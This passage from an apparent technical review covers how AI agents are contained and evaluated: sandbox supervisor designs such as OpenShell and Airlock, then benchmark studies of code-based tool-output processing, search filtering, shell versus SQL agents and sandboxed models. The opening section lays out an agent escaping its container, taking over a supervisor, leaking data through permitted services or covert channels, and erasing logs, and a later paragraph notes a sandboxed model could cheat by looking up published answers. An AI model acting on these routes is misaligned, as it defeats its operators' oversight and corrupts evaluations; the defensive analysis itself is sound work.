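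NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described the design as of May 2026, when a supervisor inside every sandbox enforced the agent's rules and started the agent as a restricted process. An agent that broke through those restrictions would have been in the same environment as the supervisor. In the newer design, the supervisor runs outside the sandbox, and NVIDIA describes the channel to it as the only permitted way out. A small program called a broker in the sandbox intercepts the agent's connection attempts and forwards them to the supervisor. An attacker who takes over the broker gains little, because the supervisor checks whatever the broker sends.

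Moving the supervisor out of the sandbox doesn't protect it from the host. If both run in containers on one computer, an agent that escapes its container and takes over the host can take over the supervisor too. Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues presented in November 2026, addresses this by placing OpenShell's supervisor and the agent in two separate confidential virtual machines. The processor and its firmware prevent all other software on the computer, including the host's operating system and hypervisor, from reading or changing a confidential machine's memory.

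The agent's machine has no usable network connection or disk of its own. It has a channel for network requests and a shared file system, and the supervisor's machine handles both. The firmware lets the agent's machine share memory only with the supervisor's machine, and neither the agent nor the host can lift this restriction while the system is running. The supervisor opens the channel to the agent's machine and accepts no incoming connections from it.

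With this design, the supervisor still enforces the rules for files and network requests even if the agent controls its whole machine, including the kernel, and the host is helping it. The agent can't read the passwords or alter the log. If it finds a way onto the internet that bypasses the supervisor, it won't have the user's credentials.

If an attacker takes over the supervisor's machine as well, the rules no longer hold and the passwords are exposed. The earlier log survives because Airlock keeps a copy in an online ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. The supervisor opens each new encrypted web connection only after the ledger confirms the entry for it. It doesn't wait for confirmation of file accesses or other network traffic, so the attacker could erase the last few seconds of those records. The ledger also lets outsiders check an agent's restrictions. A booking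 website, for instance, could verify that a request comes from an agent under a known set of rules, although this wouldn't prove that the agent is honest.

The threats that Abdollahi and colleagues exclude from the guarantee include physical attacks, flaws in the processor or firmware, and misuse of permitted services. Airlock would therefore not stop the sales agent from e-mailing the customer list if the rules allowed it. The host can still delay or stop the agent's work, and some covert channels between the host and the agent remain. The supervisor's software also has to handle hostile requests correctly, because the hardware can't correct a mistake in the code that applies the rules.

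### What the separation costs

Abdollahi and colleagues measured Airlock's speed on an inexpensive computer board that imitates the Arm technology it needs in software, because no commercial processor with that technology was available. They call the results a best-effort approximation. The agent, OpenClaw using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, worked on each of 12 tasks from a public benchmark six times with Airlock and six times with ordinary OpenShell, where the agent and supervisor shared one machine.

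Airlock increased the average task time by 7 per cent, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Work on the local machine slowed by 33 per cent, but the agent spent over 70 per cent of its time waiting for the model, which Airlock doesn't affect. The ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds, 11 per cent above ordinary OpenShell. Most of the time the ledger added came from waiting about a quarter of a second for each new encrypted connection, and a task opened almost 15.

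Some differences were larger than these averages. The channel between the two machines carried 51 to 70 per cent less data per second than a connection within one machine, so the slowdown would be greater for an agent that moves large files. The number of steps the agent took also varied between runs. On tasks that mostly used the disk, it finished 4 per cent faster with Airlock, but only because it happened to take fewer steps. Across all the tasks, local work took 28 per cent longer per step.

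Both setups had a supervisor and the same rules, so the 7 per cent difference comes from moving the supervisor to its own machine. It doesn't include the time that any gateway adds to a request, or the tasks that an agent can't finish because a rule blocks something it needs. Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agent's answers were correct in either setup.

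## Experiments on processing tool output with code

Most early experiments on code gave models short, tidy inputs, but real web services return long responses full of irrelevant fields. The most direct test on such responses comes from Kate and colleagues, a team based mainly at IBM Research. In October 2025, they had 15 models answer the same questions about the same responses, both directly and by writing Python. The test did not require internet access, so it measures only the benefit of computing on data the model already has.

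### Direct answers against Python

The researchers collected responses from six web services covering hotels, hotel rooms, rental cars, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings with the American financial regulator. They wrote 50 question templates, along with code to compute the right answers, and filled in the templates to produce 1,298 questions of three types:

- 580 extraction questions ask for a single value, such as the number of available rooms of a particular kind.
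- 394 filtering questions ask for all entries that meet a condition, such as hotels with free parking.
- 324 aggregation questions combine several entries, for instance by counting them.

In the main comparison, every model had the tool's whole response in its prompt. When a model used code, it wrote one Python function, which the researchers then ran. The model could not test or correct the function. Some prompts also included a schema, a formal description of the response's fields and their data types.

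Thirteen of the models had open weights, which anyone can download and run. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. There is little sign that the researchers favoured an IBM product, since IBM's Granite model came near the bottom at writing code.

The study's detailed scores show how many models did better with code:

| Question type | Without a schema | With a schema |
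|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 5 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Filtering | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Aggregation | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| All questions | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

Kate and colleagues report that code scored higher overall for 13 of the 15 models, which matches neither column. They also report that it scored higher for every model on filtering and aggregation, which is true only with a schema. Despite these discrepancies, the pattern is clear. Direct answers scored higher for 10 of the 15 models on extraction without a schema, and code scored higher almost everywhere else. The highest overall score was 83 per cent with code (OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b) and 70 per cent with direct answers (Claude Sonnet 4).

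Claude Sonnet 4 was much less accurate on simple questions when it used code. It answered 95 per cent of the extraction questions correctly by reading the response, but only 65 per cent by writing code, or 79 per cent when it also had the schema. A function has to name the right field, and the hotel-room responses had three fields for a room's name, each with different contents. Part of the loss may also come from the prompt, which told models to remove non-numeric characters from numeric strings before converting them to integers. A function that did this literally would turn a price of "118.50" into 11850.

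### What GPT-4o gained and lost

An overall score can hide the fact that a method fixes some answers and breaks others. For GPT-4o, Kate and colleagues tracked each question as the model switched from direct answers to code, with a schema in both cases:

| Question type | No change | Right answer lost | Right answer gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Filtering | 66% | 8% | 26% |
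| Aggregation | 58% | 2% | 40% |
| All questions | 73% | 9% | 18% |

Code therefore fixed about twice as many answers as it broke. It broke almost none on aggregation, but on extraction it broke about 80 and fixed only about six. In the study's accuracy scores, GPT-4o's overall gain was 11 points, from 64 to 75 per cent, slightly more than the 9 points in this table.

The overall gain from using code depends on the mix of questions. By the table's figures, GPT-4o would do worse with code on any workload in which more than about two thirds of the questions were extraction. A hotel's booking assistant, which mostly looks up check-in times and room sizes, could easily exceed that share, while an agent that prepares sales reports would not.

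The researchers suggest using whichever method suits each question. If GPT-4o answered all extraction questions directly and used code for the rest, its score would rise from 75 to about 80 per cent. But this requires identifying each question's type first, and GPT-4o did so correctly only 77 per cent of the time. It recognised nearly every aggregation question but missed about three in ten extraction questions, where using code is most likely to reduce accuracy.

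Deployed agents usually decide for themselves whether to use code. According to Anthropic, when Claude has the code-execution tool, it decides whether code would help and answers simple arithmetic and factual questions without it. The IBM experiment forced one method on every question, so a good agent would probably lose less on simple lookups than the experiment suggests.

### Scoring and reasoning

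The main results count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer almost exactly, allowing for differences such as capitalisation and list order. This favours code, because a function returns only a value, while a model often adds an explanation. One model derived from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,044 characters per answer on about 500 questions whose correct answers averaged six characters.

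When gpt-oss-120b answered directly, it got 58 per cent of the aggregation questions right but none of the 394 filtering questions. A model that can count entries should be able to list some of them, so it probably scored zero because of the form of its answers. The researchers also capped output at 1,000 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length before they answer.

Strict scoring makes sense if another program will use the answer, because a program that needs a price can't use a long explanation in its place. A more lenient measure is fairer if a person will read the reply. When Kate and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompts, they also used a lenient measure that accepts a reply if the right answer appears anywhere in it.

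By the lenient measure, direct answers beat code for 6 of the 15 models on filtering and 5 on aggregation. When the prompts asked for reasoning, those numbers rose to 8 and 10, a majority of the models on both kinds of question, even though code is supposed to help with them. The lenient measure probably overstates the accuracy of direct answers, since a reply that works through every room may mention the right one by accident. The true accuracy should lie between the two measures.

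The study is weaker evidence about current agents because it used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced their models several times since. Many newer models reason before answering without being told to, so the results with reasoning prompts may be a better guide than the headline result. However, newer models also write better code, and the study does not show which ability has improved more.

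The length of a tool's response probably matters more than the model's age. When the researchers varied the length from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell as responses grew, by 7 per cent for GPT-4o and by 91 per cent for the open model Mistral Large. Models also did better when the relevant record came near the end. Neither length nor position affects the accuracy of code run in an interpreter. But if the best models lost little accuracy at 80,000 tokens in 2024, their successors may need code only for much longer responses.

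The study excluded about 20 per cent of the tool responses the researchers collected because they wouldn't have fitted into a context window of 65,000 tokens, the smallest among the models tested. The longest set of company filings ran to almost five million characters, well over a million tokens. Most models can't answer directly from a response that long, so code lets them answer questions they otherwise couldn't.

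### The most accurate code saved no reading

In the IBM study, prompts that used fewer tokens led to less accurate answers, although advocates of post-processing usually promise better answers and lower token use together. Kate and colleagues had models write code under three conditions: with the full response in the prompt, with a shortened version, and with only the schema. The shortened version kept one element of every list, enough to show the structure and a sample value for each field. Every model was most accurate with the full response. The shortened version came second and the schema alone came last.

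If the model reads the full response before writing code, it saves no tokens. Showing it only the schema saves nearly all the tokens, but the model then misses details such as the "USD" before each price. Showing it one sample record as well is a sensible compromise, though it reduces accuracy somewhat.

Another of the researchers' tests shows why shortening is still attractive. They used the code that computed the right answers to strip each response down to the fields that mattered, which cut the average length from 60,968 characters to 5,056. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model, both when models answered directly and when they wrote code, so irrelevant data had lowered accuracy with both methods. But the researchers knew what to remove only because they already had the answers, whereas an agent has to work it out from data it hasn't read yet.

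An agent in a real sandbox can get around this by printing one record and then refining a filter in steps. Kate and colleagues didn't test this approach and list that among the study's limitations. Their error analysis suggests that looking at the data matters more than retrying failed code. Code by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never crashed. Most of their wrong answers came from functions that ran but returned the wrong result, so no error message would have prompted a second attempt.

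One of the paper's examples is a trip from Munich to Stockholm with a change in Helsinki. Asked for the arrival airport of the first flight, which is Helsinki, the model gave Stockholm, where the trip ends. The tool's response lists an arrival airport for the whole trip and another for each flight, and code can pick the wrong one as easily as a reader can.

### Filtering web pages before reading them

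Web research may offer larger gains, because web pages consist mostly of menus, advertising and text on other subjects. Anthropic's basic search tools put every search result straight into the context window (*Web search tool*). In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a version in which Claude writes code to filter the results first (*Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*).

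Anthropic tested two models with and without filtering and gave them no other tools. Each BrowseComp question has a single answer, a fact chosen to be hard to find. DeepSearchQA questions have several correct answers, and responses are scored by F1, which penalises both missing and wrong answers.

| Benchmark and model | Basic search | With filtering | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% | 13.3 |
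| BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% | 16.3 |
| DeepSearchQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% | 6.8 |
| DeepSearchQA, Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% | 7.5 |

Anthropic summarises the results as an average improvement of 11 per cent with 24 per cent fewer input tokens. The 11 per cent is an average of percentage-point gains. Relative to the starting scores, the gains range from 11 to 40 per cent.

These models are much newer than IBM's, and the agent could search the web in both versions, which is an important condition for a fair test. If Anthropic ran all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, chance can't plausibly explain a gain of 13 points. However, Anthropic sells both the models and the search tools, and it published the figures to announce the product.

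Filtering may not account for all of the improvement. The new tools run searches from inside a script, so Claude can also loop over many queries or open dozens of pages in one step. An agent that finds more pages can answer more questions even if it filters them badly. Anthropic doesn't report how many searches each version made, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the improvement came from better post-processing and how much came from more searching.

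### Fewer tokens, sometimes at a higher price

Filtering reduced input tokens but did not always reduce the cost. When Anthropic weighted tokens by price, filtering made Sonnet 4.6 cheaper on both benchmarks and Opus 4.6 more expensive. Anthropic attributes the difference to how much code each model writes.

This can happen because, at the usual Claude rates, a token that the model writes costs 50 times as much as one it rereads from the prompt cache. A 400-token script therefore costs as much as rereading 20,000 cached tokens. If Opus 4.6 wrote long scripts to avoid text that it could have reread cheaply, the scripts would have cost more than they saved.

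In the Anthropic guide *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API*, Li (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 find which head of a large American bank had held the post longest. Claude ran its searches through code and produced 3,842 tokens, including its reasoning and answer. It read 39,703 tokens from the cache and 130 at full price. At the usual rates, excluding the cost of storing text in the cache, the output tokens account for about four fifths of the bill.

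The sandbox itself costs very little. Anthropic charges nothing extra for code execution in requests that use the new search tools. For other requests, it charges five cents an hour after a free monthly allowance, with a five-minute minimum that costs less than half a cent.

### A sandbox with no internet connection

The sandbox in this web-search benchmark didn't need internet access. According to Anthropic's documentation, the filtering happens in a code-execution container whose internet access is "completely disabled". Claude's script calls a search or page-fetching function, and Anthropic's service makes the real request from outside the container, as in Cloudflare's code mode.

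So the gains on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA required web access, but only through two tools. A company whose gateway offers search and page fetching as named operations could in principle get the same benefit with the rest of the network closed, though an agent might still leak information in the addresses of the pages it requests.

### A competitor's version

In April 2026, Tavily, a company that sells web search to AI developers, rebuilt the method with its own product. *Dynamic Filtering* (Agarwal, 2026) describes Tavily's file of instructions, which any coding agent can follow to filter search results with Python before reading them. Using these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.7 per cent on all 900 DeepSearchQA questions, compared with the 59.4 per cent that Anthropic had reported for the same model.

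Tavily also ran both systems on 50 of the questions. Its own system scored 77.9 per cent at 37 cents per question, and Anthropic's scored 50.8 per cent at $4.65 per question. Agarwal reports that Anthropic's system ran into repeated syntax errors and other failures.

Both systems filter with code, so comparing them can't show whether filtering works. They differ in their search engine, their instructions and the software around the model, and the comparison shows how much those differences matter. The two systems scored 13 points apart, about twice what Sonnet 4.6 gained from filtering in Anthropic's own test on DeepSearchQA.

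There are reasons to doubt the size of the gap. Tavily stopped each question after ten minutes, which penalises a slower system. Li argues that outsiders often get low scores for Claude because of their settings. For example, when a conversation grows too long, Anthropic's service replaces it with a summary, and the standard summary may omit the question. The agent then asks the user to repeat the question and scores zero. Search limits can also make searches fail without raising an error in the developer's program.

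Li's guide estimates that a full run of 900 questions with the newer Sonnet 5 would cost a few hundred dollars, or well under a dollar per question, a fraction of what Tavily paid for Anthropic's version. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the guide includes the code, so a sceptic could test it by running the benchmark with and without filtering for perhaps a thousand dollars.

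Tavily's filter runs in whatever shell the agent has, and its search command contacts Tavily's service directly. A closed container like Anthropic's would block that request, but a gateway could allow it with a single allowlist entry.

### Programmatic tool calling beyond search

Dynamic filtering is a special case of programmatic tool calling. Anthropic's documentation cites the 11-point and 24-per-cent figures as evidence for programmatic tool calling in general, but they come from the same experiment and shouldn't be counted twice.

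Anthropic's other results are less dramatic. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) reported the first of them, and the current documentation adds more recent ones.

| Workload | Effect on accuracy | Effect on tokens or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complex research tasks (2025) | Not reported | 43,588 tokens down to 27,297 |
| Internal knowledge retrieval (2025) | 25.6% to 28.5% | Not reported |
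| GAIA, questions for general assistants (2025) | 46.5% to 51.2% | Not reported |
| Project management with 75 tools | No change | About 38% fewer billed input tokens |
| τ²-bench, customer-service tasks | No change | About 8% higher cost |
| Customers' requests with 10 to 49 tools | Not reported | Typically 20–40% fewer tokens |

Accuracy improved only where the agent had to find information, and by less than in the web-search test. The 2.9-point gain on knowledge retrieval could easily be chance if the test had a few hundred questions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it had. On project management, the only benefit was that the agent used fewer tokens. That is useful to a company with a large bill, but it doesn't support the claim that code makes agents more accurate.

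The τ²-bench result fits the theory well. An agent that changes an airline booking has to judge each result before its next call, and the responses are presumably short, so writing a script adds overhead without any benefit. Anthropic tells developers that such workflows do not benefit from the feature and advises them to measure their own traffic before enabling it widely. This result is more credible than the favourable ones because a vendor has no commercial reason to invent it.

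The savings on customers' requests are harder to interpret. Those customers chose to enable programmatic calling, presumably because their work suited it, so other customers shouldn't expect the same savings.

The software company Red Hat got its 53 per cent saving on one task that involved searching, scheduling and work in a code repository. Most of the saving came from shorter tool definitions. Red Hat doesn't explain how it calculated the 53 per cent, and none of its published figures gives that number directly. The largest context during the task shrank by 27 per cent, from 49,697 tokens to 36,518, and the number of tokens written to the prompt cache fell by 63 per cent.

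The same figures show that the context grew more with code than with direct calls, by 9,883 tokens instead of 8,492 between the first turn and its peak. On this task, the agent's scripts, searches for tool names and failed attempts apparently took up more room than it saved by keeping tool results out of the prompt. The agent also needed 25 turns with code, compared with 21 with direct calls.

Red Hat tested only one task with one model, which can't establish much, and it reports no accuracy figures. It disclosed the extra calls and retries, and the system is free, experimental software.

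### When a shell loses to a database

All of these tests compare using code with not using it. Redpanda's claim is narrower because it specifically recommends standard Unix commands. A January 2026 test compared a shell with a tool built for querying data, and the shell performed much worse.

Goyal (2026), in *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, asked agents questions about a collection of GitHub issues and pull requests. Some questions were simple, such as how many open issues mention security. Others required the agent to link records, for example to find reported bugs that someone later claimed to have fixed. One agent queried a database in SQL, another used bash on the same data stored as JSON files, and a third could only search and read the files.

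| Agent | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Bash shell | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| File search and reading | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

Goyal runs Braintrust, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. He did the test with Vercel, a hosting company that sells sandboxes and makes the shell program used in the test, so the result went against Vercel's commercial interest. Vercel's version of the post, *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, links to results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

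The shell agent failed even though it wrote more sophisticated chains of Unix commands than agents usually produce. The data was spread over 68,000 files, and commands that should have finished in milliseconds hit a ten-second limit because the shell program checked every file. This may be why the agent did worse than one with no shell. It also didn't know how the JSON was structured. Describing the structure helped but did not close the gap to SQL. A schema also helped in the IBM study, where it raised Claude Sonnet 4's score with code by 12 points.

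The test also had faults. Five questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, and a data-loading error made some counts off by one. After Goyal and Vercel fixed these problems and sped up the shell program, the gap narrowed considerably, though neither version of the post gives the new scores in its text. The table therefore records a flawed first run, and 52.7 per cent is not a reliable measure of what a shell can achieve.

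The result isn't an argument against post-processing, because an SQL query is also code that runs on data before the model reads the output. The SQL agent used about a seventh of the tokens of the shell agent, the kind of saving that advocates of code execution promise. However, it had the advantage of data already sorted into tables with named columns, whereas agents often have to work with nested JSON from unfamiliar services.

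In a further experiment, Goyal gave one agent both the database and the shell. It queried the database and then often checked the answer by searching the files. This agent was consistently correct, while the agent with only SQL made occasional mistakes, but the extra checking roughly doubled the number of tokens used. The second check is probably worth the money for a revenue question whose answer goes to the board.

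A smaller case does little to contradict this. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* describes an agent at Vercel that answers questions about company data. After Vercel replaced most of the agent's specialised tools with a shell, its success rate rose from four out of five test questions to all five. One extra question is no evidence of better accuracy, and ZenML, a software company, is retelling Vercel's account. The agent also still wrote SQL to get its answers and used the shell to read well-documented files that explained what the company's data meant, so it is closer to Goyal's combined agent than to his shell agent.

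Companies can include both in one sandbox. Anthropic's closed container has a shell and SQLite, the database program used in Goyal's test. An agent there can load a long response into a table, query it in SQL and read a few rows to check them, without a network connection. It still has to understand the response well enough to put each field in the right column.

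## Experiments on giving a model a whole computer

Besides filtering a tool's response, an agent with its own computer can install a chemistry program, search a folder of reports, or count the letters in a sentence it has just written. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these abilities help with tasks unrelated to programming. They call their method LLM-in-Sandbox.

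### The same models with and without a computer

Seven models answered the same questions with and without a sandbox. Without it, the model just wrote its answer. The sandbox was a Linux container with Python, a few scientific libraries and an internet connection. In the sandbox, the model had three tools, for running shell commands, viewing and editing files, and ending the session, and it could take up to 100 turns.

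Cheng and colleagues deliberately kept the sandbox basic to isolate what the computer itself contributes. Results from products such as Claude Code don't show this, because those products combine a computer with ready-made tools and many other refinements.

The questions came from six existing benchmarks covering competition maths, undergraduate physics, chemistry, specialist medicine, questions about long sets of documents, and instructions with precise formal requirements. The table shows scores in per cent and changes in percentage points. The averages cover the six larger models and leave out Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters.

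| Domain | Average change, six larger models | Largest gain | Losses among the six | Change for Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +8.2 | Qwen3-Coder, 26.0 to 41.5 | None | −13.5 |
| Physics | +5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 37.6 to 45.2 | None | +2.7 |
| Chemistry | +4.3 | MiniMax-M2, 54.0 to 68.4 | None | −7.1 |
| Biomedicine | −0.4 | Qwen3-Coder, 14.4 to 18.2 | GPT-5, 55.8 to 49.0; Kimi-K2, 40.4 to 35.4 | −0.8 |
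| Long documents | +2.0 | MiniMax-M2, 52.3 to 58.5 | Qwen3-Coder, 24.6 to 23.9 | +1.9 |
| Following instructions | +5.3 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 60.3 to 74.7 | MiniMax-M2, 73.0 to 61.3 | −4.7 |

Cheng and colleagues write that strong models "consistently benefit" from the sandbox and improve in every domain. Their table shows losses in 4 of the 36 results for the six larger models, and on average these models did slightly worse in biomedicine. Eight of the 32 gains are below two percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance with a few hundred questions. The claim is also partly circular, because the researchers' analysis of how models used the sandbox defines strong models as those that did better with it.

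The gains in maths and physics are more convincing because all six larger models improved in both. The instruction-following gains of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose from 59.3 to 72.0 per cent, are also too large to be plausibly due to chance. One of these tasks asked for three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. The model wrote a script to check its draft and found lengths of 90, 95 and 91 characters and a repeated "the". It then wrote a second script that combined sentence parts and found 363 sets that met both conditions. Improving an answer by testing it with code in this way needs no internet connection.

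The losses may come partly from the instructions. The standard sandbox prompt said that the model "MUST write code to a file and execute it" and banned writing an answer such as "A" directly into a script. That works for solving equations, but the biomedical benchmark uses multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on medical knowledge. When a model can answer from memory, writing a calculation doesn't help. However, the chemistry questions were also multiple-choice, and none of the six larger models did worse on them. The researchers adjusted the prompt slightly for each domain, but they didn't test a version that made code optional for the model, as Anthropic's products do.

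Some results changed between versions of the paper. Qwen3-Coder's gain in maths fell from 24.2 points in the January version, *LLM-in-Sandbox Elicits General Agentic Intelligence* (2026), to 15.5 in the current one. Kimi-K2's result in physics went from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.7. The overall pattern is similar in both versions, but individual results deserve little weight.

### Long documents

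On the paper's questions about long documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 11.9 per cent when the documents were in its prompt and 61.8 per cent when they were files in the sandbox. The model had the sandbox in both cases, so the difference comes from where the researchers put the documents. Without a sandbox, Claude read the documents in its prompt and scored 60.5 per cent, so giving it a sandbox with the documents as files raised its score by only 1.3 points.

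| Model | Plain, documents in prompt | Sandbox, documents in prompt | Sandbox, documents as files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.5 | 11.9 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8 | 16.8 | 63.8 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 58.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 60.3 | 51.0 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 24.6 | 30.5 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Average | 47.6 | 35.6 | 49.6 |

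Moving the documents from the prompt to files raised the average sandbox score by 14 points, which put it two points above the average for plain answers. Three of the seven models scored higher in the sandbox when the documents stayed in the prompt.

The paper does not explain why Claude and DeepSeek did so badly with the documents in the prompt. They may have had too little space left for commands and their output, since the researchers limited each run to 131,072 tokens, including the prompt, and a set of documents averaged about 100,000. But GPT-5's performance did not drop under the same limit, so this can't be the whole explanation.

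### Fewer tokens, but only for long documents

The abstract reports that the sandbox cut token use by a factor of up to eight. That figure comes from Qwen3-Coder on questions about long documents, where average use fell from 102,900 tokens to 12,900. The model answered only about a quarter of these questions correctly, with or without the sandbox. Token use fell by between 72 and 85 per cent for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi.

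On most other tasks the sandbox increased token use. DeepSeek used 3,600 tokens on an average chemistry question without the sandbox and 22,000 with it. Across the five domains other than long documents, the four models measured used 1.2 to 5.9 times as many tokens with the sandbox. The paper reports an overall reduction of 16 to 51 per cent, but this depends on long documents making up a sixth of the questions.

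Qwen3-Coder used four times as many tokens on maths with the sandbox, so part of its gain, the largest recorded, may come from reasoning for longer. That can't explain every gain, because Kimi and MiniMax used fewer tokens on maths with the sandbox and still scored four to five points higher.

The paper counts each token once, so it leaves out the cost of processing the prompt again on every turn. The larger models averaged 27 turns on long documents. If DeepSeek's context grew evenly over 27 turns to its final 25,400 tokens, and processing a token again cost a tenth of the normal price, the run would cost about as much as 58,000 ordinary input tokens. The plain version used 90,300, so the saving would be 36 per cent instead of 72, before counting the higher price of output tokens.

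*Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how far token counts and costs can diverge, in more than 20,000 runs of open models as coding agents. One common method keeps only the latest ten tool outputs in the prompt. Without a discount for cached text, it cut two models' costs by 19 and 25 per cent. When cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, it raised their costs by 116 and 87 per cent, mainly because each deletion invalidated the cache. Documents that stay in files don't cause this problem, since they never enter the prompt. But the researchers also found that agents with less in their prompts often take extra steps to recover what is missing, and an agent that has to search files may do the same.

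The sandboxes used few resources in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Each container needed at most about 200 megabytes of memory, and executing code took less than 4 per cent of the total time. The effect on speed varied by model. MiniMax answered 2.2 times as many questions per minute with the sandbox as without it, while DeepSeek answered 0.6 times as many.

### Computing and the internet arrived together

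The experiment's main flaw as a test of code execution is that the sandbox gave each model code execution, files and internet access at once, while the plain version had none of them. Any gain could come from any of the three. Cheng and colleagues report no run with the network switched off in the paper or its appendices.

Internet access also lets a model cheat by looking up solutions to published competition problems. The researchers rewrote the questions to make them harder to look up and checked a sample of runs by hand. They report that the reasoning in these runs was valid, but the model could still have cheated in runs they didn't check.

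Their records of the models' actions provide indirect evidence. They searched each run for signs of using external resources, handling files and computing. The January version gives the share of turns that showed each activity, with figures for the models that benefited from the sandbox.

| Domain | External resources | Files | Computation | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 8.1% | 8.1% | 43.4% | 9.7 |
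| Physics | 9.4% | 16.1% | 5.4% | 7.9 |
| Chemistry | 18.4% | 13.7% | 11.3% | 14.1 |
| Biomedicine | 4.3% | 27.3% | 12.7% | 6.5 |
| Long documents | 0.2% | 26.2% | 4.5% | 27.2 |
| Following instructions | 2.3% | 29.9% | 11.8% | 10.2 |

These rates suggest that local computing explains much of the benefit. Maths had the largest average gain and by far the most computation. On instruction-following tasks, models gained over five points while rarely using the internet, and on long-document tasks they hardly used it at all. Looking up facts seems most useful in biomedicine, but the models rarely tried it there, and on average they gained nothing.

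The rates are too crude to settle the question, because a model needs only one turn to install a program that it then uses for the rest of the task. In one chemistry task, the model needed the structures of compounds but had only their names. After a chemistry library failed to load, it installed Java and OPSIN, which converts names into structures. Its method depended on the few turns that used the network.

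The categories are also imprecise. "External resources" covers both installing software and fetching web pages, which a gateway might treat very differently. It also includes any use of certain chemistry and biology libraries, even when they are already installed. "Computation" covers equation solvers, long loops and similar code but not ordinary arithmetic, which may explain its low rate in physics.

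Only a run without the network can separate the effect of the computer from that of internet access. Cheng and colleagues have published their code, and Docker, the software that runs the containers, can disconnect a container from the network with one setting. A fair comparison would need common scientific packages installed in advance. A fourth condition, a plain model with a search tool, would show how much internet access helps without a computer.

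### Training a small model to use the sandbox

Qwen3-4B did worse with the sandbox in four of the six domains. Cheng and colleagues say it "wanders". It averaged 23.7 turns per task, nearly twice as many as the larger models, but fewer than 3 per cent of its turns involved files or computation.

They then trained it in the sandbox with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. The tasks were general questions about texts such as encyclopedia articles, fiction and news. They stored the texts as files, sometimes among unrelated ones, so the model had to find the relevant file before answering. None of the tasks came from the benchmarks.

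| Domain | Plain, before | Sandbox, before | Plain, after | Sandbox, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 46.0 | 32.5 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
| Physics | 22.9 | 25.6 | 23.0 | 30.3 |
| Chemistry | 56.4 | 49.3 | 57.8 | 63.3 |
| Biomedicine | 10.2 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| Long documents | 8.6 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Following instructions | 33.7 | 29.0 | 33.7 | 38.7 |

After training, the small model did better with the sandbox in all six domains, so its earlier losses were largely due to lack of practice. Its answers without the sandbox also improved in five domains, and they included more checks of earlier steps.

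Training in a sandbox improved the model's later sandbox score in maths. The model scored 33.1 per cent after training on the same material without a sandbox, 37.7 per cent after training with a sandbox but with the texts in the prompt, and 53.3 per cent after training in which it had to find the texts in files. In biomedicine and software engineering, however, training with the texts in the prompt led to higher scores than training with files.

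Cheng and colleagues point out that the trained model used the computer's abilities in a larger share of its turns. Computation rose from 2.9 to 7.2 per cent of turns, and file handling from 2.9 to 7.3 per cent. But the average number of turns fell from 23.7 to 7.0, so the model computed slightly less often per task, about 0.5 times instead of 0.7. Mainly, it stopped wasting turns. Training gave no reward to attempts that ran out of turns or tokens before submitting an answer, so some of the improvement may come from learning to submit an answer in time.

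Qwen3-Coder, which could already use the sandbox, changed less. Its sandbox score on long documents rose from 23.9 to 36.1 per cent, but its next largest gain was 3.0 points, on software engineering. It lost 0.6 points in biomedicine and 2.3 in following instructions, although the paper describes its gains as consistent.

### Audio and video without eyes or ears

A computer can also let a model work with material it can't process directly. In *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave audio and video tasks to Codex and Claude Code, coding agents whose models accept only text and images. The agents worked in a sandbox with standard media software. A typical agent extracts still images from a video with ffmpeg, transcribes the sound with a speech-recognition model and then reads the results.

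The researchers compared them with native models, which take in audio and video directly. They used all the questions in the OmniGAIA benchmark and the first 100 questions per level in two others, SocialOmni and LVOmniBench. The table shows the best score of each kind in per cent.

| Benchmark | Best native model | Best coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| OmniGAIA, questions that combine media with outside facts | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 66.1 | GPT-5.4, 75.0 |
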